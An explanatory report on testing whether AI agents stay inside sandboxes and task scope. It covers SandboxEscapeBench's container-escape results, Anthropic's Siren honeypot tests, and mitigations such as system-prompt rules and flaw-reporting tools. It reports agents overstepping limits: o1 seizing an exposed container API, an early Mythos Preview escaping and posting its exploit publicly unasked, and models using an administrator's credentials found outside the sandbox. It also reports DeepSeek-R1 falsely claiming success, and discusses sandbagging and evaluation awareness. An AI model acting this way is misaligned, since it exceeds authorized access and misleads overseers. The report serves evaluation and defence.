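# Evaluating whether AI systems stay within sandboxes and deployment bounds

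## Sandboxes, permissions and what a test of them can show

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands and tool calls in a loop. It might read a file or run a program, then use the result to choose the next step. Developers use agents to write software, administer servers and look for security flaws, often without a person approving each step. Because a command can do serious damage, such as wiping a database, agents usually work inside limits. The main technical limit is the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Other limits are only instructions, such as being told to leave the customer records alone. Researchers now test whether agents can get past both kinds of limit and whether they do so unprompted, but it is harder to determine how far to trust a reassuring result.

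### From the AI box to the coding agent

Before today's AI agents existed, discussions of "boxing" an AI mostly imagined a person guarding a superintelligence. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal AI box experiments, the weak point was the human, whom the AI might persuade to let it out. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) brought the subject closer to ordinary computer security. Babcock and his colleagues argued that a powerful AI with unknown motives should be tested before anyone relies on it, but that testing could itself be dangerous because the AI might falsify the results or break into other machines. They proposed containment to make such testing possible, but expected long-term safety to come from systems that don't need to be contained.

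Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it hinders the people who use it. Heavy containment, such as letting the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions, might hold a superintelligence but would cripple research. Light containment, such as firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines, is what a busy laboratory will tolerate. They had little faith in any one of these light measures, because every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. So they proposed nesting several different kinds of barrier, with tripwires to shut the system down if it behaved oddly. They also feared that researchers would disable a secure but irritating container the first time it got in their way.

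On that scale, the sandboxes around today's agents are mostly light containment, and they are now routine. In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released the tools it uses for sandboxing. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its American counterpart CAISI and the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research had also adopted them. In October, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced sandboxing for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Part of the attraction was convenience, since a confined agent doesn't have to ask permission as often. People now use sandboxes so that they can leave agents to work, a more ordinary use than the 2017 proposals had pictured, which was to contain a rare and alarming prototype.

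### One command, from the model to the machine

A language model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns that text into action by passing on the model's commands. It also gives the model tools, memory and a budget. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, is a typical harness. *Sandboxing*, a page of its documentation, gives a simple example in which the task is to find out whether a directory contains a file called "bar.txt".

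The model writes a request to use a file-listing tool. Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the request and starts the tool's code. That code sends the listing command to the sandbox, where Docker, a widely used program for running containers, executes it. The output returns to Inspect, which by default keeps at most the last 10 megabytes and adds them to the text that the model reads next. The model then answers or requests another command, and the loop continues until the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. Testers keep a transcript of each run, which records the agent's reasoning, commands and results.

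In this arrangement, the model runs outside the sandbox, and only its commands take effect inside. A sandbox escape therefore means reaching files, systems or networks that the sandbox was meant to block; the model need not have copied itself anywhere. The sandbox also does not confine everything the agent can trigger. AISI points out that cutting a container's network connection does not affect a web-search tool, because the tool runs outside the container.

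### Containers, virtual machines and the way out to the network

The security of a sandbox depends a good deal on whether it shares a kernel with the host machine. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and all other programs go through it to reach files, memory and the network. A container is a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. The kernel gives programs in the container a restricted view, with their own files and network, but a flaw in the kernel can give them access to the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by another layer of software called the hypervisor. Hypervisors have flaws too, but an agent that gained full control of a virtual machine's kernel would still need to exploit one of them to reach the host.

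People still use containers because they are fast and most software runs in them without changes. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, note that the largest cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, such as very small virtual machines, while much of the open-source agent world relies on plain Docker. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, covers weaknesses in the kernel, in the software that runs containers and in the software that manages many of them at once.

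Many sandbox weaknesses come from settings rather than programming errors. Inspect's automatic Docker configuration switches the network off, but a tester who supplies their own configuration replaces the automatic one entirely, including that setting. Docker's usual default allows outbound internet access, so a tester can connect an agent to the internet just by omitting the setting. Patching does not fix such omissions, nor does it protect against a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

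Many tasks need some network access, if only to download a software library. The usual compromise is an outbound allowlist, a list of destinations that programs in the sandbox may contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that traffic in Claude Code has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the domain against the list and prompts the user about new ones. OpenAI runs its own coding agent, Codex, in a similar way, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

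An allowlist restricts which domains an agent's traffic can reach but does little to control what the traffic contains. Anthropic acknowledges that its filter does not otherwise inspect traffic. If an approved site accepts uploads or fetches other pages on request, the agent's reach is wider than the list suggests. File limits and network limits also depend on each other. According to InfoQ's (2025) account of Anthropic's reasoning, an agent with open network access could send out secret keys it finds on the disk, and an agent with unrestricted disk access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

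### What an agent can do and what it may do

All the limits described so far are enforced limits, which software or hardware imposes whatever the agent chooses. For example, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user names the files and domains that commands may access, and the operating system applies the rule to every command and every process a command starts. A stated limit is one that the agent's instructions mention, or that the agent should infer, but that the agent is able to cross. Products combine the two. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces and an approval policy on when the agent must stop and ask.

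Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in one repository. While searching the code, the agent finds a configuration file with a working password for the live customer database. The network allows the connection because other software on the same machine needs it. If the agent logs in to see what real records look like, it breaks no enforced limit, because the database accepts the password as designed. The agent had technical permission but no authorization, since nobody asked it to touch customer data and a sensible contractor would know not to.

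The agent overstepped its scope, the set of actions and systems that the person in charge has authorized for a task. Scope depends on the task, not on whether the agent has a working password. If the company had asked the agent to find out whether that old password still worked, the same login would have been within scope. Much of a task's scope is also left unstated. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) notes that people expect a coding agent not to delete the production database, even if they never tell it so. In security testing, where a client contracts for attacks on some machines and not on others, an agent that accesses the wrong machine may have committed a crime.

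Developers could try to enforce scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that authorizes only the operations a user's request implies and blocks everything else, such as a payment to a different recipient. This is hard because someone has to work out what a request implies, which ordinary access control does not attempt. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control dealt with agents that do harmless but unrequested things. For now, staying within scope depends largely on the agent.

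### Can it, does it, and would anyone have noticed?

People often run together three different questions about a confined agent.

A capability test measures whether a model can break a limit when it is told to try. In SandboxEscapeBench, for example, the prompt tells the model that it is in a container and that its job is to get out.

A propensity test measures whether a model does something, such as breaking a sandbox limit, without being told to. Siren, an evaluation that Anthropic published in November 2026, gives agents routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Anthropic phrased the question as "When an AI agent can escape its sandbox, will it choose to?" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026).

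Would the test have revealed it? This question is about the test, and it applies to both kinds.

The chance that an agent escapes during a job is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Capability tests give evidence about whether attempts succeed, and propensity tests about how often they happen. The table below covers the two reassuring results, both assumed sound for now: a failed capability test (the model tried to get out but did not succeed) and a clean propensity test (the model did not try to cross the limit).

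| | Inclined to cross the limit | Not inclined to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to cross it** | A failed capability test excludes this. A clean propensity test excludes it only for situations like those tried. | A failed capability test excludes this. A clean propensity test does not. |
| **Not able to cross it** | A failed capability test leaves this open. A clean propensity test excludes it only if the model had an opening it could use, or if failed attempts would have shown. | Neither result excludes this. |

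A failed capability test rules out the top row, and for that particular sandbox this is enough, whatever the model is inclined to do. The model may still belong in the bottom left cell, meaning that it would get out if it could. That case is safe until the next model is stronger or somebody misconfigures the container. A propensity test that finds no violations is most informative when the model had a real opportunity to commit one. If the model never found a way out, the result is little evidence of whether it would have used one. Siren therefore uses flaws that are easy to find, and Caldwell and colleagues run each of their tasks once with no restrictions to check whether the model can do the forbidden thing at all.

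The assumption that both tests are sound is the weak part. A model may fail a capability test because of poor elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, budget or training. A better harness or ten times the token budget might have produced an escape. The model may also fail by chance, since one that succeeds in 45% of attempts will still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. Or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test. These possibilities all weaken the inability argument, which is that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing.

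Clean propensity results are also hard to interpret. Caldwell and colleagues observe that an agent that fails a restricted task may have declined to break the restriction, been incapable, been confused by the extra instructions, or broken the restriction and failed anyway. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by reading the transcript. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently once it recognizes a test, and that the rates from such searches depend partly on which scenarios the testers happened to find. The sandbox itself can reveal the test, which is why AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* examines how much an agent can discover about its testers from inside.

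The table is less reassuring if the two tests fail together. A model that is both able and inclined, but underperforms in the capability test and behaves well in the propensity test, produces the same results as a harmless model in the bottom right cell. Repeating the same two tests will not distinguish them.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Companies usually sell agents with further protections around the model, such as filters that block requests for hacking help or a second model that reviews each command before it runs. Testers often remove these protections. Marchand and colleagues left out deployment-time defences, including monitoring and intrusion detection, to measure escape capability directly. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Siren without its product safeguards to measure the model's own behaviour.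 If a filter stops an attempt, testers can't see what the model would have done without it. This matters because filters miss things and a developer's own staff may use the model without them.

A test run without safeguards measures a configuration that few customers will use. A high escape rate in such a test does not mean that the product escapes at that rate, which can only be learned by testing the product with its safeguards on. Removing the safeguards also makes the test riskier, because the test's own sandbox has to hold an agent that nothing else is restraining. Marchand and colleagues therefore put the target container inside a virtual machine, which is meant to hold the model if it escapes the container.

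## SandboxEscapeBench: can a model break out of a container?

Researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well a model can get out of a container when the prompt tells it to try. They published their first results in March 2026 but soon had to add more, because Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, had solved every task at least once.

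### Eighteen containers, each with a weakness

The agent starts with a command line inside a container, which runs on a virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues put a one-line text file, known in security competitions as a flag, on the virtual machine outside the container. If the agent submits the right line, it has read a file outside the container, so it has escaped. It is still inside the virtual machine, which the researchers set up to have no known vulnerabilities.

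Requiring a flag makes the scoring independent of what the model claims. This mattered because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims. It submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and 94 in its worst run.

The prompt explicitly permits the model to do anything necessary to complete the challenge. It also tells the model that it is helping an ethical security company and where on the host to find the flag. If the model replies without issuing a command, the harness automatically tells it to continue.

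Every container has a weakness that the researchers put there on purpose. They sorted the 18 tasks by the layer of software in which the weakness lies:

- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers at once. In one of them, the container's account has permissions that it doesn't need.
- Eight concern the runtime, the software that starts and runs each container. Most of these are bad settings, such as giving the container administrator powers over the host.
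- Six concern the host's kernel. Five of these are old programming errors in Linux.

Across the three layers, eight tasks depend on bad settings and ten depend on published flaws dating from 2016 to 2024. A careful administrator would have fixed all of these settings and flaws, though AISI points out that bad settings arise easily in developer tools and hurried prototypes.

A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. The three tasks at level 1 are obvious misconfigurations that a professional who knows containers could exploit in under ten minutes. The three at level 5 are complex flaws that would take the same person one to two hours with internet access. Three tasks are at level 2, seven at level 3 and two at level 4. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. One agreed with the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the other on 10. Most disagreements were by one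 level, so the scale is usable but rough.

Each model attempted each task five times, which is too few to estimate its success rate on a single task precisely. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 100%, and five failures with a rate anywhere up to 43%. The averages over all 90 attempts are more informative.

### The first nine models

In the first round, the researchers tested nine models and allowed each attempt up to 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts (95% interval 40% to 60%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% (39% to 59%). GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% (19% to 37%).

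The average success rate of one half combines tasks the models almost always solved with tasks they never solved. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in every attempt at levels 1 and 2, in about 40% of attempts at level 3, and in none at levels 4 and 5. Within level 3, both models solved the same three tasks almost every time and never solved the other four. For a container with one of the simpler mistakes, the relevant success rate is therefore close to 100%.

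AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public. Smaller models did much worse. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, escaped in one of every ten attempts overall and failed most attempts even at level 1.

The low score of GPT-5.2 is harder to explain. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened the model's skill as an agent, but they couldn't check this without access to the training details. Their transcripts point to another factor. GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. That percentage probably represents 12 failures out of 13, because the researchers analysed one transcript per task for each model.

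GPT-5.2 refused outright at the start of 4 of the 18 tasks, and about 46% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal. The model often said it would continue only if someone confirmed its authorization. The harness sent its automatic reminder in response, hundreds of times in some failed runs, but this rarely got the model to continue. Some models recovered from such refusals and went on to escape.

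GPT-5.2 failed all 35 of its attempts at level 3, while GPT-5 succeeded in about two out of five. Some of that gap may be a real difference in ability, but the score also depends on persistence and willingness, so weak elicitation may explain part of it. The results don't show how much better GPT-5.2 would have done if it had kept going. A developer who took its score of 0.27 as the limit of what it can do would be assuming that it will always give up as easily as it did in this test.

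### What a larger budget or a hint changes

Averaged over many tasks, the success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Individual tasks behaved differently. On one task with excessive file-read permissions, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a minimum amount of work, and runs that ended sooner had little chance. On another task, where the host's running programs were visible from inside the container, successful runs used very different numbers of tokens, so several short attempts might have used the same budget better than one long one.

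A failure at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot exploit a flaw. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the absence of successes at 100,000 tokens, for instance, as proof. An attacker with money can buy more tokens, retries and parallel attempts. Marchand and colleagues argue that a containment test has to account for how many of each the model will have in use, since any of them can push it past a threshold.

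In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which kind of weakness the container had, which separates finding a weakness from exploiting it. Below 100,000 tokens, the hints made both models much faster, so most of the difficulty early in an attempt lay in finding the weakness. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well without them. Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it had to explore, and that a hint narrowed its search too soon.

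The benchmark's simple harness gives the model a command line and a way to submit answers, but no web-search tool or lasting memory. An agent that could look up the version of the software around it might find hints like those in the hint experiment on its own. Marchand and colleagues accept that more sophisticated agents could score higher, so the first results are better read as a minimum for the models tested.

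### Claude Mythos Preview and the second round

In the second round, the researchers kept the tasks and prompts but raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows results for four newer models and three from the first round, taken from the revised tables by Marchand and colleagues. The last column is a count from their per-task results.

| Model | Token limit | Success per attempt (95% interval) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Tasks solved at least once |
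|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.27 (0.19–0.37) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 14 of 18 |
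| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 18 of 18 |

Opus 4.5 has three different reported scores. The original 0.49 is the share of its attempts that succeeded, 44 out of 90. The revised 0.52 is also a share of attempts, but the revised tables include fewer attempts and two successes on a level 5 task, where the first version had none. Marchand and colleagues also write that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of "samples", their word for single attempts. This figure is almost certainly the share of tasks the model solved at least once, because it matches ten out of 18 tasks and doesn't match either share of attempts.

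The distinction matters because the researchers compare the 56% with 100% for Mythos Preview, which is also the share of tasks solved at least once. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of individual attempts. On either measure, it did far better than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than five months earlier. For comparison, Marchand and colleagues note that scores on Cybench, an older test of hacking skill, took about 18 months to rise from 10% to 82%.

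However, Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.5, and the first round had shown that more tokens alone lead to more escapes. Some of the improvement must come from the extra tokens, but the headline figures don't show how much. A fairer comparison would give Opus 4.5 the larger budget, or count only the escapes the newer models made within their first 2.5 million tokens.

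There are still good reasons to think that Mythos Preview is the much stronger model. The other three models in the second round had the same budget, and none of them scored above 0.68 or solved a level 4 task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into one index and also finds that Mythos Preview is a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws in code. It adds that scores on many of the tests first used to compare the model with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which can hide a large gap. SandboxEscapeBench has some of this problem, because all the stronger models solve nearly every task at levels 1 and 2, so a third of the tasks no longer help to tell them apart.

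### Agents that broke the sandbox

In the long runs, the agent sometimes crashed its own sandbox while trying out an exploit, which left it unable to run commands. The researchers had not seen this kind of failure in the first round. It accounted for 47% of GPT-5.5's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's, 65% of Opus 4.6's and all 14 of Mythos Preview's.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for measuring whether an attacker gets the data, but the scores probably understate what a model could do with a sturdier container or a second try. On the harder tasks, success levelled off as the budget grew. The researchers decline to call this a limit of the models, because crashes caused much of the plateau.

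Crashes may also explain why Mythos Preview did far worse at level 4 than at level 5, which should be harder. Seven of its 14 failures came from the two level 4 tasks, and all seven ended in a crash. Those containers may break easily, or the experts may have rated the tasks' difficulty too low.

Most crashes affected only the container or the software that runs it. But in 18 of the 75 crashes the researchers identified, the virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on its kernel. In these cases the agent had disabled the layer meant to contain it, though it had not escaped from the virtual machine. A company running other work on the same virtual machine would have lost that work too. After a crash, the newer models often tried to tell the evaluators what had happened. GPT-5.5 also tended to refuse to continue, which accounts for most of the refusals in its transcripts.

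### Four routes that nobody planned

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had reached the flag in four unintended ways. Two used default login details that the researchers' setup tool had left on the virtual machine. In the other two, the model exploited an easier kernel flaw in the same old version of Linux instead of the one under test.

The researchers closed all four routes, since a task meant to test one flaw should not reward the use of another. The episodes are also useful evidence for anyone who relies on a sandbox. Specialists built these containers and thought hard about their weaknesses, yet they still overlooked some, and a model can escape through any one mistake. Opus 4.5 found one of the four shortcuts on the same level 5 task that accounts for its two successes in the revised table, although that may be a coincidence.

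### SandboxBench, a smaller relative

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AISI's Inspect framework, contains a related benchmark with a similar name, *SandboxBench*. Of its 15 challenges, eight are container escapes, three require the agent to send data out past a network filter, and four require it to find planted passwords and keys. An escape counts only if the agent writes a file on the host, a stricter condition than reading a flag. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges when the prompt included hints about which techniques to use. With hints, the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, since GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini each passed the same five of seven escapes. The documentation gives no results yet for the harder version without hints.

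Failed escapes need to be checked individually, because some result from faults in the test setup. Two of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures reveal little about the model for this reason. In one challenge, the container lacked files that the agent needed to build its exploit. In another, the planted secret was supposed to be on a cloud service that the testers had not set up. A third failure came in a container with default settings and no deliberate weakness, where an escape would have required a new technique or an unknown flaw in Docker. This is the closest that either benchmark comes to testing an ordinary, properly configured container, but the result is for a model from 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since.

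### What the scores leave out

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can escape from a container that has a known weakness and that nobody is monitoring. A company can't use the results to estimate how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained system.

The most obvious limitation is that the public tasks contain no unknown flaws. A model that does well on them has shown that it can recognize a documented weakness and adapt a known attack, but not that it can find a zero-day. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which the public scores don't cover.

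The tests also ran with very little monitoring. Many attempts were noisy, and some successful ones by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took more than 100 messages, which would give an alert defender time to act. But most successes took fewer than 25 messages, and a defender who checks the logs once a day would find out too late.

SandboxEscapeBench also doesn't test whether an agent can break through a hypervisor, because the flag is on the virtual machine and the agent never has to attack the hypervisor to reach it.

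Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default. They recommend tight settings to prevent the misconfigurations, prompt patching to fix the known flaws, and stronger isolation around the container. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, gives the same advice. It published guidance on containers in February 2024 (LexisNexis, 2024), well before these results. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC holds that a standard container generally doesn't provide a strong security boundary by itself. It recommends a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and privileges the program doesn't need.

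Microsoft likewise states in its documentation that it does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary between "hostile" tenants, meaning customers who use the same machine and might attack each other. Microsoft was writing about human attackers, but an agent that runs untested code or reads instructions from strangers on the web is in a similar position to such a tenant, whether or not the model would try to escape on its own.

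The benchmark clearly shows that the best models can escape from containers with ordinary mistakes in them, which supports the advice about containers. It gives weaker support to the advice about hypervisors, because the researchers did not test whether the models could escape from one, though they relied on a hypervisor to contain the test.

### Two escapes outside the benchmark

The best-known early case dates from 2024. OpenAI's system card for o1, the document on risks and testing published with the model, describes a hacking exercise in which the model was supposed to attack software in another container. That container never started because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found a management interface for the host's containers that OpenAI's staff had accidentally left exposed. It used this interface to start a new copy of the broken target and obtain the flag.

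The prompt told the model to get the flag, but nobody had told it to leave its container or take control of others. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model had gathered more access when it could not reach its goal by the expected route, a pattern that has long worried safety researchers. The weakness was of the same general type as the one in a level 1 task of SandboxEscapeBench, but here it was a real mistake in OpenAI's test environment.

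Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a more serious episode with an early version of the model. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained general internet access and emailed the researcher, who learned of its success from the unexpected message.

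The instructions asked for both the escape and the message, so some retellings are wrong to say that the AI broke out on its own initiative. The model then posted details of its exploit, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public, apparently to demonstrate its success. This went beyond even a very permissive task, and it could have helped somebody else use the same weakness. Because this was a single episode with an early version, we can't infer from it how often the released model would do something similar.

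## Siren: does a model leave an insecure sandbox?

In SandboxEscapeBench, the prompt tells the model to break out, but an agent doing ordinary work, such as repairing a backup, may come across a hole in its sandbox along the way. Anthropic reports having seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox during such work. It also warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presents Anthropic's test of how models behave in this situation.

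### The parts of a scenario

Each Siren scenario combines a weakened sandbox, a routine task, something useful outside the sandbox, and some tempting text.

Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five common tools. The lightest use Linux namespaces, which give a program its own restricted view of the machine. Some are Docker containers, and others are gVisor containers, which add a layer of software between the program and the host's kernel. The strongest are small virtual machines. Each sandbox has an easily found weakness, either a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability.

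The tasks are harmless software development and system administration. Some cannot be finished inside the sandbox, and the correct behaviour then is to stop and say so. The useful item outside the sandbox, which Anthropic calls a honeypot, is an important file, a credential such as a password, or a service that imitates part of the internet.

The tempting text might tell the agent to search thoroughly, stress how much depends on the work, or add a deadline, but it never permits the agent to leave the sandbox. Infobae reports that Anthropic used Claude to write and test these texts, and that AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or that authorized the agent to leave.

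Together these parts make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. The weakened sandboxes all run inside a hardened outer sandbox with no internet connection, which still confines an agent that escapes the inner one.

### One scenario from start to finish

In an invented scenario with the same parts, an agent in a Docker container has to find out why a company's nightly backup has stopped and get it running again. The backup needs a login for the storage server, but the container doesn't have one. Because of a misconfiguration, the agent can read some of the host's files, and one of them contains an administrator's login for that server. The prompt says that the backup has to work before tonight's maintenance, and that the agent should look everywhere and list what it checked.

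The agent sees in the logs that the storage server is rejecting the connection. It searches the container for a login and finds none. It could stop here and report that the task needs access it doesn't have, which would be a clean result. Instead it keeps searching, notices the host's files and finds the administrator's login in them. It runs the backup with that login, reasoning that whoever asked for a working backup would want this. The backup succeeds, and the agent reports that the job is done.

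This ending follows the typical case of misuse in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers interpret this as the model putting its task ahead of security. The agent has no hidden plan and intends no harm, but it still uses an administrator's login that nobody gave it.

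### Looking, using and misusing

Siren records three outcomes, each narrower than the one before. A model *reached outside* if it looked at, accessed or tried to access something outside the sandbox. It *used* the honeypot if it took advantage of it. It committed *misaligned use* if it used the honeypot in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits. In the backup example, the agent reached outside when it looked through the host's files. It used the honeypot when it ran the backup with the administrator's login, and this was also misaligned use unless something in the prompt could reasonably justify it.

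Anthropic ran six of its models without its product safeguards. The four newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were 0.6% to 1.6%. The two older models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5, had rates of misaligned use of 12.7% and 25.8%. If each model ran each scenario once, that is roughly 10 to 27 cases for each newer model and about 440 for Mythos 5. The older models also reached outside the sandbox much more often, according to Head Topics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*.

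*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for the middle outcome, any use of outside material, from a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Because these scenarios differ from Siren's, subtracting Siren's misuse rates from these figures would not give the share of acceptable use. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large in both tests.

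The newer models' rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, as 杨 (2026) points out in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. They reached outside the sandbox more than ten times as often. Some press reports confuse these two outcomes. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) says that the newer models tried to leave the sandbox in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* also gives this figure as the rate at which models left the sandbox, and concludes that the problem of misalignment has practically disappeared.

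*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) makes the opposite mistake and treats every case of reaching outside as an escape. Those cases include failed attempts, so 32% is only an upper limit on how often any of the newer models got out. Cross also describes the models as well constrained, although Anthropic had deliberately weakened every sandbox.

### The wording that drew models out

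Anthropic also ran the scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed. Removing the deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points, according to Faisal. Removing both the phrases that granted wide powers over the machine and the instructions to look everywhere and list the places searched lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

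None of the newer models started above 32%. If the comparison used the same starting rates, at least three of them must have fallen to 9% or less. How often they reached outside the sandbox therefore depended mostly on a few phrases about searching and authority, and very little on pressure.

This makes the rate of 21% to 32% less alarming as evidence about the models' intentions. An agent with broad authority over a machine and an instruction to look everywhere has some reason to think it is allowed to look at a file it can see. The text doesn't grant permission to leave the sandbox, but it makes permission easier to assume. Misaligned use is the better measure of misconduct because it excludes any use that a reasonable reading of the text would allow.

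The result still matters in practice for people who run agents at work, because they often write "check everywhere" in a prompt without thinking about the sandbox's boundary. An agent that takes the phrase literally may open private files, even if it never misuses them.

### Written rules

The simplest mitigation was a passage in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. The passage described the sandbox and gave six rules, including bans on reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, and sending data to unapproved destinations. The agent had to stop and say so if the task required access it didn't have.

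With this passage in place, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, and the newer models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The fact that a few sentences prevented most of this behaviour suggests that much of it came from uncertainty about the boundary.

Mythos 5 responded less well to the rules and still reached outside the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic. Because the rules reduced every model's rate by at least 68%, its rate without them must have been around three quarters or higher. The newer models therefore reached outside less often than Mythos 5. When they did, they went on to misaligned use in fewer than 8% of cases, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for Mythos 5.

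The cases that remain with the rules in the prompt are more serious, because an agent that reads the host's files outside its workspace is now breaking an explicit instruction. In the original scenarios, the agent had to infer where it was allowed to go. Even with the rules, Mythos 5 reached outside its workspace in almost one scenario in four.

### Tools for reporting a flaw

An agent that finds a hole in its sandbox may see only two options: use the hole or give up on the task. Anthropic added a third by giving the model a tool to report the hole to the people who manage the sandbox. The tool reduced the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. The figure for the written rules is a relative reduction, so the two aren't directly comparable. For example, a fall from 30% to 3% is a drop of 27 percentage points but a relative reduction of 90%.

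A second tool let the model see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the newer models reached outside the sandbox in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. The written rules produced lower rates for these models, but reports also tell the sandbox's operators what to fix, a benefit the rates don't measure.

### Auto mode

The third mitigation was auto mode, a feature of Claude Code and other Anthropic products that checks an agent's commands before they run, so the agent can work without asking the user to approve each step. Cross cites research showing that people become less careful about approvals over time, so an automatic check may be safer as well as more convenient. According to 杨, auto mode checks whether an operation matches what the user intended. It therefore tries to enforce scope, which a sandbox can't do by itself.

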